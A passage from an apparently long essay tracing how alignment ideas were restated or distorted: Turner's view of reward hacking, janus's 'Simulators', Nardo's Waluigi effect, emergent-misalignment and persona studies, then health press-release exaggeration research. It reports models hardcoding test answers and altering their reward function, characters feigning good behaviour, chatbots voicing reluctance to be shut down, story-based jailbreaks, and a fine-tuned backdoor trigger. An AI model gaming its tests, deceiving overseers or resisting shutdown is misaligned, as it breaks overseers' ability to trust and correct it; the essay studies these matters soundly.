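Turner has meanwhile had to explain what he meant about reward. Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. People have asked him whether this behavior, a form of reward hacking, proves him wrong. In a post written in 2025 or later, he answers that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is finding an unintended way to meet a specification, which models do often. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by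 rewriting the code that calculates it. His 2022 post was only about the second. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which, by his count, Claude altered its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Here Turner is clearly correcting a misreading of his own idea, though he blames the word "reward" more than his readers. He had almost made the same mistake himself when he drafted a post conceding that part of his prediction had failed, then remembered that the prediction wasn't about this kind of cheating.

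The original wording is partly responsible too. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. It adds that such an agent needn't have any internal representation of reward. A model that copies the test answers gets reward without completing the task, so a reader could reasonably think the definition covers it.

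Some critics think the post misled people in the opposite direction. One commenter argues that its claims apply only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that it leaves readers with a "grossly inflated belief" about humans and language models, which the commenter says do pursue reward. The commenter relies on the scope Turner specified in 2023, but one of the algorithms he named there, PPO, has been widely used to fine-tune language models. The commenter's stronger point is that a model trained on human writing has already learned to imitate people who plan ahead, whichever algorithm is then used to fine-tune it.

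Turner now partly accepts this. In 2022 he had assumed that an agent would develop other goals before it had any concept of reward. He no longer endorses that argument, because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it wants reward for its own sake, which is the only case Turner's prediction covers. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may want reward for its own sake, but it may also want reward as a means to something else, be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or be repeating text about AI from its training data.

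## Language models as simulators, from 2022

Shard theory describes learners shaped by rewards. On 2 September 2022, two days before its central essay came out, a LessWrong user called janus posted "Simulators", which is about networks that have only learned to predict text. In it, janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to creatures living under those laws. A blog essay by Scott Alexander brought the comparison to a wide audience in January 2023. Some readers have since concluded that a language model runs a detailed copy of the world, or that it must be harmless. The post supports neither conclusion, although some of its wording encourages both. (According to a commenter, janus was two people, Kyle and Laria.)

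### Laws and characters

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks the next piece at random according to those probabilities. When a model trained to predict its data is used this way, janus calls it a *simulator* and the things that appear in its text *simulacra*. A simulacrum can be a person or, for example, a storm in a story.

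In one comparison, janus uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. janus compares the model to the rule and a character to a glider.

Suppose someone gives a base model the opening *"Should I put my savings into the silver mine?" The stranger thought for a moment and replied,* and runs it twice. In the first run, the stranger is a swindler who says, "Every penny, and before Friday." In the second, he is a surveyor who says, "No. I've been down there, and there's no silver." The parameters and the prompt are the same both times. There is no single answer to whether the model believes there is silver in the mine, but you can ask what the swindler claims or what the surveyor knows.

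A random draw can decide which character you get. Say a swindler and a surveyor are equally likely at first, and a swindler would begin with "Every" 40% of the time and a surveyor only 5%. Once the program has drawn "Every":

odds that the stranger is a swindler = 40% ÷ 5% = 8 to 1

A good predictor will now mostly continue with what a swindler would say. If the prompt had described the stranger as a surveyor, the odds that he was a swindler would have been lower before he spoke.

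People tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with one prompt and announced what it couldn't do. In reply, janus cited cases in which a different prompt produced much better results. Reordering the examples in a prompt, for instance, had raised accuracy by up to 30%. They compared judging GPT-3 by one prompt to concluding that the laws of physics haven't mastered a course because one student failed the test, when another student governed by the same laws may pass. They also warned that the comparison with physics isn't exact, and that a language model's knowledge can't be purely a property of the text it is continuing.

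### Neither agent, oracle nor tool

Bostrom and others had sorted hypothetical AIs into types. An *agent* pursues a goal, an *oracle* gives true answers, a *genie* carries out commands and a *tool* does one specific task. In janus's view, none of these types fits a base model.

janus's *prediction orthogonality thesis* holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the model's own. Such a model will write two characters with opposite goals into the same scene, and then ruin both their plans if the story seems to be heading that way.

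Training doesn't reward a language model for taking steps to make text more predictable, improve itself or avoid shutdown, though someone who sees the model as an agent with the goal of accurate prediction might expect it to do all three. The model's predictions never become part of the texts it has to predict, so it can't choose easier texts. By contrast, janus mentions an image generator trained to fool a second network that looked for fakes. It drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. It could do this because it chose which pictures the second network judged.

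The oracle type doesn't fit a base model because a good predictor of human writing has to predict human mistakes. A base model may continue a question with a wrong answer or a joke. People can use the model as a tool for many tasks and get it to follow instructions like a genie, but it was trained to predict text, not to do any of those tasks in particular.

According to janus, a base model is a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that it has learned to predict and hasn't acquired some other aim. They listed as an open question whether this will hold for powerful models. They presented the idea as a frame, a way of describing models that makes them easier to reason about, and reported no experiment.

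### Alexander's essay

Alexander published *Janus' simulators* on 26 January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. He asked readers to forget ChatGPT and remember early 2022, when a language model might respond to a request for a poem about trees with something else entirely. He kept Janus's comparison with physics, the argument that the older types of AI don't describe language models, and the distinction between the model and its characters. He explained that GPT-3 isn't lying when it writes that it likes him, because it is predicting what a certain character would answer, and if that character were Darth Vader, it would threaten to destroy him.

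His main addition is the claim that ChatGPT is a model simulating one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". He had thought that fine-tuning from human feedback turned a simulator into something like an oracle or a genie, but he changed his mind after reading a remark by the blogger nostalgebraist. "GPT can only simulate," he wrote, so rewarding and punishing it only changes which character it simulates.

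That is a stronger claim about fine-tuned models than janus had made. They had listed the effect of fine-tuning as something still to work out, and a reply under the post, evidently theirs, shows why it was unclear. The usual training objective, described earlier in connection with Goodhart's law, subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a weight called β. The best possible result of that training is:

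new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

If β is 1, the reward works like a piece of evidence in the prompt, and the result is still a simulator in janus's sense. But the reply gives 0.001 as the weight used in an Anthropic paper, which is like counting the same evidence a thousand times. If the base model considers two outputs equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01, the odds become about 1.01 to 1 when β is 1 and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.001. Real training also stops long before this optimum, so we can't use the formula to predict what sort of system comes out. Alexander introduced his view with "What I think now", which makes it an addition rather than a misreport.

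Alexander may have unintentionally changed janus's idea by suggesting that the model has a character of its own. He wrote that to simulate is also to pretend, and that a simulator "wears many masks". His illustrations showed the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. But janus had wanted a word for something that roleplays without implying that "someone is behind the mask". Although Alexander says plainly that GPT isn't an agent, a reader who remembers only the illustrations may think it is one.

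The essay ends by applying the idea to people. Alexander suggests that babies begin as prediction engines, and that their parents reward and punish them until they play a pleasing character and forget they are anything else. He calls his own character "Scott". He apologized in advance for this part, calling it wild speculation. The comparison isn't part of janus's argument, though janus had listed human imagination among things that resemble simulators.

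### Simulating and emulating

*Simulator Theory*, a wiki entry by Jose and others, defines simulator theory as a way of understanding large generative models. It says that a model trained on a large body of text simulates "the mechanics underlying our world", wording that also appears in a copy last edited on 30 December 2024. A newer version says instead that the model simulates the mechanics of "the process that generated that corpus", and explains that this may mean the people writing or what they write about.

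The change to the wiki entry is an improvement. Janus said a model learns the "(semantic) physics of the training distribution", meaning the regularities in how texts continue. Readers of the older entry could easily picture a model of the Earth running inside the network. But the wiki's editors invented little, since janus also wrote that GPT clones "the behavior of a universe".

Under the post, a commenter, evidently Charlie Steiner, set out what several slogans should and shouldn't mean:

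| Slogan | Intended meaning | Mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT is a simulator | Drawing text from it step by step is a simulation, and the text is the simulated world | It keeps track of the physical Earth and moves it forward in time |
| GPT can simulate many people | It can produce long stretches of text that read like many different people's writing | A sentient copy of each person thinks inside it |
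| Only simulacra know facts | Some characters state a given fact more readily than others, and no way of asking is neutral | It records what each person on its simulated Earth knows |

Another commenter traced the confusion to a difference between *simulating* and *emulating*. By the commenter's definition, a conventional weather model emulates the weather, because it divides the atmosphere into many small cells and calculates what happens in each. GraphCast, a forecasting network from DeepMind, simulates the weather, because it has learned from past data how weather tends to develop. On this reading, a language model simulates writing the way GraphCast simulates weather.

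The commenter seems right about what janus meant, since janus wrote that a "behavioral" simulation of people needs no scan of anybody's brain. The commenter's account of how the words are used is less convincing. The commenter concedes that most people call the conventional weather model a simulation, and janus once uses "emulating" loosely where the commenter's rule would require "simulating". A third participant's terms are harder to misunderstand. A *behavioral simulator* imitates what a process produces, and a *procedural simulator* imitates how it works.

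The difference affects what people try to use the models for. Some proposed asking a language model for the most cited alignment paper of 2030. To answer correctly, the model would have to work out several years of history in detail. A behavioral simulator would only produce something that looks like a paper from 2030, which is much easier and much less useful.

### Safety and minds

A reviewer of the post, evidently the LessWrong user habryka, reported meeting people who drew confident conclusions from it. Some said that developers could safely make language models as large as they liked, because larger models would only produce more faithful simulations. Others said that these models could never surpass humans. The reviewer gave no names or dates, so it is hard to say how common these readings were.

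The first has some basis in the text. janus argued that predicting text doesn't encourage a model to seek power as a means to other ends, at least not in the way that rewarding the consequences of its actions would. One reader asked whether this meant that the simulator itself would never undergo a sharp left turn. But the claim is about what training encourages, and it depends on the condition about inner alignment. The characters can still be dangerous, and janus noted that a model's output can have the effects of an agent that kills you even if the model doesn't care what happens.

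One of the answers Alexander offered was that a pure simulator would be safe. In the next, he imagined someone asking a simulator for the best way to get paperclips and receiving a program that turns the simulator into a paperclip maximizer. In February 2023 he wrote that such AIs would have human failings, and that one with a gun might shoot people because it was buggy or even angry.

The second conclusion contradicts the post, in which janus wrote that something able to predict everybody is "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts". Their main example was weak, though. They said a system called the Decision Transformer had achieved record results after training on random behaviour, but a reader who had run the experiment replied that training on random data gave only 4% of the performance that expert data gave.

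Saying that a language model is "only simulating" also doesn't rule out that something about it matters morally. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, suggested that GPT-3 might be an engine driving many agents, and that perhaps those agents are what we should assess for consciousness. His suggestion changes what we would assess but leaves open whether it is conscious. Alexander's version casts doubt on a chatbot's descriptions of itself, since it would call itself Darth Vader if training rewarded that. This doubt applies to denials too, so a chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no more reliable than a claim to have them.

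### What janus said about the misreadings

In a later review of their own post, preserved in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus wrote that the post "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things". They thought people who found it controversial had "mostly misunderstood its object-level content", but added that these readers had sometimes correctly guessed things janus believed and hadn't written. As a correction from the post's own author, this is unusually vague, because it doesn't identify the misunderstanding.

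When a reader proposed "speculator" as a better word, janus, who evidently wrote the reply, agreed that "simulator" wrongly suggests an exact and predictable copy, but objected that "speculator" makes the model sound like an agent. Elsewhere, janus explained that a simulacrum is physically a string of text, although people often use the word to mean a character, who disappears when the scene changes even if the text goes on. Janus also corrected the idea that a transformer is trained only to predict the next piece of text, explaining that training also shapes its internal calculations at each point to help with later predictions.

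The strongest objection came from habryka, who thought the core thesis was wrong. habryka argued that simulating something means working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly. A language model often can't predict text that way. In an example borrowed from Yudkowsky, a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" could start with the two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read only "8,633" has to find the factors, so imitating the writer's steps won't help.

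Zack M. Davis replied that this missed the point. He agreed that language models probably don't work by running a simulation forward, and that "Maybe Janus should have chosen a word other than 'simulators'." But he said the post had described the most surprising development in AI for years, that developers could copy intelligence from data, and that Bostrom's 2014 list of AI types had no place for such a system. The reviewer answered that most of the post's sentences stop making sense without the idea of simulation, and that by such a loose standard AlphaZero, a program that looks ahead through possible chess moves, would be a simulator too. Steiner replied that AlphaZero is different because you can't give it the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it carry on like Carlsen.

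Someone else suggested a rule of thumb for predicting what a base model will write, which is to work out who or what most likely produced the text so far and then ask what that person or process would write next. The rule is a good first approximation, though it fails for prime factors. According to habryka, it merely restated the task the model was trained on. A reader with a similar complaint said that if you ask why GPT-4 wrote something, the answer "it was simulating someone who would" explains nothing about the network.

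These critics are right that the framing doesn't explain how a network makes each prediction. They haven't shown that janus claimed it did, though the passages about learning the "physics" of text make it easy to think so. habryka also conceded that the bad predictions might come from readers.

Readers could also agree with the idea too quickly to understand it. In his review, nostalgebraist complained that people praised the post and then went back to asking whether "the AI" was racist or power-seeking. They still confused what a model can write with how it answers one prompt, and with what its fine-tuning rewarded.

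### From simulacra to assistant personas

*Simulator seminar sequence* treats the simulator idea as a theory still under development, with structures to discover and problems to solve, whereas janus had offered a vocabulary. A later explainer for newcomers, *How can LLMs be understood as "simulators"?*, keeps the distinction between model and character. But it suggests that a model which answers correctly after a second prompt "knew" the answer all along, which comes close to treating the model as a single mind again.

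The idea reached *Nature* in 2023 through *Role play with large language models*, by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. McDonell and Reynolds are presumably janus's Kyle and Laria, so the paper is partly the originators' own restatement. In its example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If you make it answer the final question again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. The three authors deny that the simulator has goals of its own. They also warn that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do real harm if it can act in the world, a warning that rules out the comforting reading of janus's post.

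In "the void" (2025), nostalgebraist asked who the assistant character is supposed to be. Developers first asked base models to continue conversations with a helpful AI that didn't yet exist, so the models had almost no text about it to draw on. He argues that the character was badly underwritten, and that models fill the gap with whatever people have written about AI, including stories in which AI turns on people. The Waluigi effect, a 2023 conjecture about assistants flipping into their opposites, also uses janus's vocabulary.

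Researchers have since looked for characters in the networks' internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified patterns of activity linked to traits such as malice and flattery, and used them to detect when fine-tuning was changing a model's character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, compared the activity of several models as they played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant character, and long conversations about emotions or philosophy tended to move a model away from that character.

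These results partly answer the complaint that describing a model in terms of characters explains nothing about the network, since researchers can now measure and alter something that corresponds to a character. They don't show that the network runs a copy of anyone's mind. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that early training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This is close to Alexander's account of ChatGPT, but he wrote that GPT "can only simulate", while they leave open whether a fine-tuned model also has aims that don't belong to any character.

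## The Waluigi effect, from 2023

The *Waluigi effect* is the idea that training a chatbot to have a certain trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite trait. It is named after Waluigi, the spiteful rival of the good-natured Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. The argument for the effect builds on janus's picture of a language model as a simulator of many characters. As the term spread, some writers presented the conjecture as an observed fact, and others applied the term to almost any chatbot that misbehaved.

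### Who named it

In February 2023, Microsoft gave some users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. They soon posted conversations in which it was rude, lovesick or threatening, and sometimes called itself Sydney. On 18 February, janus wrote on Twitter that forcing a character to be extremely one-sided "will often invoke an opposing shadow".

Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* traces the name to 20 February, when a Twitter user called kartographien wrote that fine-tuning from human feedback seemed to create a "shadow" assistant with the opposite of the desired traits, but added that it was early days and "we don't know for sure". janus used the name the same day. Someone else may have coined it, because kartographien wrote that this "is called" the Waluigi effect, as if the term were already in use.

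Cleo Nardo then published a long LessWrong post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, at the beginning of March, and thanked janus in it for comments. The post contains the first full argument for the effect, so the argument is Nardo's even if someone else thought of the name.

### Nardo's argument

Nardo begins with how prompts affect a base model's answers. If you describe a character called Alice as smart and honest, the model becomes more likely to have her answer correctly, because people described that way are usually right. But the model's output also depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles. If you write that Alice has never made a mistake in her life, the prompt starts to look like fiction, and in fiction such a character may well be wrong or lying.

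Nardo then gives three reasons why asking for a trait might make its opposite easier to elicit. First, people mostly write down rules where somebody breaks them. Second, stories often pair a hero with a villain, or reveal that the hero was a villain all along. Third, once you have specified a character, specifying its opposite takes little extra information. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves a set of possibilities, so it takes 20 bits to pick one character out of about a million. If you have specified a polite, honest, helpful character in that much detail, you can get its opposite by adding "but the reverse", which takes perhaps one more bit. Nardo considers these three reasons aspects of one principle.

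The post's running example is a chatbot that is supposed to be against croissants. If a novel opened with such a character loudly denouncing croissants, a reader might suspect that the character secretly loved them.

Nardo calls the well-behaved character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi. A waluigi may pretend to be a luigi, so a polite reply is consistent with either character. A luigi has no reason to be rude, so a single rude reply rules out the luigi. Nardo concluded that a conversation can turn from luigi to waluigi but will hardly ever turn back, and that waluigis are therefore "attractor states", like the valley in Soares's argument about good thinking.

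If so, human feedback may not help. Raters reward polite answers, and a waluigi pretending to be a luigi gives the same polite answers as a real one. This is close to deceptive alignment, except that the deceiver is a character and not the network. As evidence, Nardo cited Bing's chatbot, which turned hostile in the published conversations and stayed hostile. Nardo also cited experiments in which larger models, and models with more training from human feedback, more often said worrying things, such as that they didn't want to be shut down. Nardo argued that if the theory is right, this kind of training can't solve alignment and probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

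Nardo labelled the step about attractors a conjecture and made the conclusion about human feedback conditional on the theory, but stated the effect itself without qualification. Nardo opens the post by promising "a mechanistic explanation of the Waluigi Effect". People normally explain things that happen, so a reader could reasonably suppose that somebody had already observed the effect.

The argument about bits also has a gap. It shows that the opposite character is short to describe, but not how often the model plays that character. Training for politeness makes rude replies less likely, but also makes "the reverse of this" a convenient description. Nardo gives no way to tell which change is larger.

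### What readers objected to

Several readers attacked the claim that a long enough conversation always ends with a waluigi. One gave a small example. Suppose a luigi always writes the letter A, while a waluigi writes A half the time and B the other half. If the two are equally likely at first, each A doubles the odds that the writer is a luigi:

odds of a luigi after *n* As = 2ⁿ to 1

After ten As, the probability of a waluigi is 1/1025, and it falls further with each additional A. Half of all conversations never contain a B. Nardo had treated good behaviour as no evidence, although each A is weak evidence against a waluigi, and this evidence adds up.

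Another reader argued that part of the conjecture still holds because a language model can take in only a limited stretch of text, called its *context window*. If the window holds ten letters, the probability of a waluigi never drops below 1/1025, so a B will turn up eventually, and the waluigi may then write nothing but B. The average wait for the first B is about 2,050 letters, but with a window of 100 letters it would be more than 10³⁰. A waluigi that writes B only once in a hundred letters is harder to rule out. After a full window of a hundred As, its probability is still about 27%, and the first B would come within a few hundred more letters on average.

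In a reply evidently by Nardo, the author agreed, offered to be "less dramatic than I was in the article", and wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". Text can also get stuck in other ways, such as by repeating one word forever.

Readers also disputed the evidence. One had used a story from Nardo's post to get a harmful answer out of ChatGPT, but found that it went back to refusing when asked for more. Nardo asked how the reader knew that the character refusing was a luigi and not a deceptive waluigi. That is a poor defence, because if a waluigi can also refuse, it is hard to see what observation would count against the theory. Another reader pointed out that fiction is also full of gruff characters who turn out to be kind, so one rude reply needn't rule out a luigi. Nardo thought such characters were probably rare, and that one of them might still give out forbidden information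 to maintain the pretence.

One commenter called the section about human feedback "by far the weakest argued". If training on human feedback stops a model from behaving as a pure simulator, an argument that assumes a pure simulator no longer applies. Another commenter doubted that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. This commenter suggested that Bing's chatbot might just have been fine-tuned badly, and said that ChatGPT seemed to have become harder to trick as OpenAI trained it further. The same commenter added that more capable models follow strange prompts better whatever their training, so comparing an old model with a new one can't isolate the effect.

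A third commenter expected the problem to mostly go away once models had been trained on enough conversations in which an AI assistant stays helpful, because the models would learn that assistants don't follow the rules of fiction.

*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a follow-up post, argues that training for a simple trait won't make its opposite easier to get if both are already common in the training data. This seems right for a trait like politeness. A base model will already write a rude character if you ask for one, so training it to be polite can hardly make rudeness easier to get.

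Nardo also described a deeper problem with treating a model as a mixture of characters. If a model writes "yes" half the time, you can describe it as one undecided character or as two characters who are each certain. Nardo appears to have warned in a comment that without a rule for choosing between such descriptions, the theory is "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

### How the term spread

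The earliest retellings were memes, including a picture Michaël Trazzi posted on 3 March that combined Waluigi with the shoggoth from Alexander's illustrations. Know Your Meme defined the effect as a theory that training an AI towards one behaviour probably makes it more likely to show the opposite behaviour too. This definition still presents the effect as a theory but strengthens the claim, because an opposite trait can become easier to bring out on purpose without appearing more often by itself. The site's summary of Nardo's post makes an even stronger claim, that human feedback "invariably" teaches the AI the opposite of what the programmer wants.

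A magazine explainer, Fortune (2023), followed on 27 May. It also called the effect a theory, but one about systems "fed with seemingly benign training data" that produce the opposite of what users were looking for. In Nardo's account, training towards a trait causes the problem, however good the data is. Another important change is that the explainer makes the user the victim. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to hot-wire a car gets exactly what they asked for, which is the opposite of what the company wanted.

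On 4 July, Steven Byrnes edited LessWrong's wiki entry *Waluigi Effect*. It defines the effect as how easily people can prompt a language model to switch "to a diametrically-opposite personality". This is probably the most useful definition for describing chatbots, since anyone can check it, but it leaves out the claim that training makes the switch easier. Under this definition, a base model without such training could show the effect. The Alignment Forum's copy of the entry attributes the effect to "a variety of causes", including stories in which a character was evil all along, and refers readers to Nardo's post for more. It also counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples.

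Elon Musk used the term ten days later to promote his new company, xAI. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, place his talk on Twitter on Friday, 14 July. According to CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, he said that if you program a set morality into an AI, "you can basically invert it and get the opposite", which he called the Waluigi problem. His solution was an AI that is as curious and truth-seeking as possible. (A transcript on Readwise turns Luigi into "the Ouija".)

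Musk kept the idea that a trait comes with its opposite, but he drew a conclusion that Nardo's argument doesn't support. Truth-seeking is a desirable trait like any other, so if the effect is real, training an AI to seek the truth should make it easier to get it to lie.

By February 2024, Wikipedia's article *Waluigi effect* opened by describing "a phenomenon" in which a chatbot "goes rogue" and may produce results opposite to the designed intent, either unexpectedly or because someone prompted it to. This first sentence only gives the misbehaviour a name. The second gives Nardo's claim fairly accurately, but calls it a "principle". The article had also reached a large audience through the "Did you know" section of Wikipedia's front page, where a commenter on Nardo's post had noticed its subject. In October 2025, after a deletion discussion, editors agreed to merge the article into the one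 on AI alignment, according to a notice on Wikipedia.

Academic writers also changed the idea's status. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the effect an "empirical phenomenon" and cites Nardo, whose post reports no controlled experiment. The paper then treats a language model as a combination of several personas and works out how the personas must change when something constrains the combination. Similarly, if two numbers must average 5 and you raise one to 8, the other must fall to 2. This mechanism is clearer than Nardo's, but a mathematical model of the effect is not evidence that it occurs in chatbots.

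| Account | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, March 2023 | Training for a trait makes the opposite easier to bring out | Stated as an effect, with a conjecture about attractors |
| Know Your Meme, around March 2023 | Training for something makes the opposite more likely | Theory |
| Fortune, May 2023 | Harmless-looking data makes AI say the opposite of what users want | Theory |
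| LessWrong, July 2023 | A prompt can easily reverse a chatbot's personality | Phenomenon, causes uncertain |
| Musk, July 2023 | Programming a morality risks creating its inverse | Known problem |
| Wikipedia, February 2024 | A chatbot "goes rogue" | Phenomenon |
| *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, September 2025 | Training for a trait can make the opposite easier to bring out | Empirical phenomenon |

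Some accounts moved further from the original idea. Envisioning's glossary entry *Waluigi Effect* dates the term to 2022 and applies it to any persistent, coherent behaviour that is the opposite of the intended objective "or deeply misaligned with" it. That definition would include the coin-game agents, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though they had the wrong goal rather than an opposite character.

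Other summaries kept the uncertainty. *What is the Waluigi Effect?*, an explainer, describes what would follow "if the Waluigi Effect is real and robust". *AI (mis)alignment, Waluigi, and the Knobe Effect* calls it "still speculative and poorly understood". The essay suggests another possible cause, the Knobe effect from social psychology, in which people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional. It presents the connection as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

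Neither Nardo nor janus appears to have publicly corrected any of these accounts. Nardo's admission that the transitions aren't inevitable revised the original post.

### Bing and Grok

The most famous news story about Bing's chatbot, by Kevin Roose in the *New York Times*, appeared on 16 February 2023, four days before the first known use of the term. Later writers applied the term in retrospect. The Alignment Forum's example is a story that the chatbot reportedly wrote about itself, in which Sydney is bound by rules and wants to be free. This example fits Nardo's first reason well, because the user had asked for a story and the rules gave it a plot.

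In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". No major news report that applied the term "Waluigi effect" to Grok has turned up, though the term seems to suit the case well, especially after Musk's talk. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. If that is right, Grok was overdoing what its developers had asked for, and Nardo's mechanism isn't needed to explain the posts.

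### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

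In one control, the code was just as insecure, but the user asked for it for a security class. That model showed almost no broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the result. In the main experiment, training on secretly harmful code probably made the model behave more like someone who would write it. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and hardly ever without it, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

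These results support one part of Nardo's argument, that a character's traits are linked. Changing a single habit brought several other bad traits with it, much as adding "but the reverse" would. The results don't test Nardo's main claim, that training a model to be good makes a bad character easier to reach, because Betley and colleagues trained a model to do something bad and found that it behaved badly in other ways too.

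The missing comparison is between models with the same general ability but different amounts of training for a good trait. It would measure how much prompting or fine-tuning each model needs before it shows the opposite trait. A reader suggested something close to this under Nardo's post in 2023, asking whether models trained on human feedback show more waluigi-like behaviour than base models.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a small part of the answer. It reports the same broad misalignment after training on incorrect data in other subjects, after reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. The last result matters most here, because if safety training created the bad character, models without it shouldn't turn bad in the same way. Safety training therefore isn't necessary for the change, though it might still make it easier.

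The study also found patterns of activity inside the networks, which it calls "misaligned persona" features. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. The feature sometimes signaled misalignment before the model's answers showed any. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in the text that models first learn from. This fits Nardo's view that the villains come from stories and other human writing, and suggests that models learn them before being trained as assistants.

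### Getting the good character back

In the persona-features study, fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. Nardo's idea of attractors might lead you to expect that misalignment would be hard to reverse.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared how models described themselves before and after such repairs. A higher score means that a model described itself as more misaligned:

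| Fine-tuning data | Original model | After misalignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Trivia | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Realignment undid about 83% of the change in the models trained on trivia, but less than half in those trained on code. Both figures are based on the models' descriptions of themselves, which are weaker evidence than their behaviour.

Neither study refutes the conjecture about attractors, because that was about a single conversation, in which the network's parameters stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so a model could be stuck in a bad character until the conversation ends and still be easy to retrain. The argument about bits even suggests that retraining should be easy, since it works equally well in reverse: once a villain has been specified in detail, it takes only one more bit to specify a hero.

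The closest recent evidence on the Waluigi effect in conversations comes from *The Assistant Axis*, which reports that models can drift away from the assistant character. But drifting away from a character isn't the same as turning into its opposite.

None of these studies was designed to test Nardo's argument, and it was readers who compared them with the Waluigi effect. The studies' own explanation is closer to Anthropic's persona selection model, in which training picks out one character from many.

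*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, from May 2026, proposes that the harmful fine-tuning not only changes which character a model picks but also damages its ability to keep its characters consistent and distinct. The model's replies would then depend less on which persona the prompt asks for. Such a model would struggle to sustain a waluigi in Nardo's sense, because a waluigi has to stay in character well enough to pass for a luigi.

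## What studies of research summaries have measured, 2014 to 2026

Most of the errors in the eight alignment cases came to light because somebody complained or looked for them, so the cases can't show how often summaries go wrong. To measure that, researchers have to choose a set of summaries before they know which are faulty, and compare each with its source. Most studies that do this are about medicine and health. No such study of summaries of alignment or AI safety texts has turned up, at least among research preprints.

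### Press releases and news stories

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, asked whether exaggeration in health news starts with journalists or universities. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories about the same research.

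Coders looked for three changes from the journal article: more direct advice, stronger causal claims from studies that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, where "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. Two people independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed 91% of the time.

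| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the distortion therefore appeared before journalists wrote anything, in texts that the scientists had usually approved. Similarly, proponents of "earning to give" supplied the simplified version of the idea themselves.

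The study is correlational. Some articles may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could each exaggerate them independently. The coders also used the journal article as the baseline without judging whether it was right, so a press release that repeated an article's overstatement of its own results counted as accurate.

Press officers may leave out caveats because they fear that cautious stories won't get coverage. In the 2014 study, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the fear in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine British press offices. The researchers suggested changes to 312 press releases just before they went out, and the press offices could refuse any suggestion.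 Some releases were assigned wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. Others were assigned a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both changes. A control group was assigned only an irrelevant synonym.

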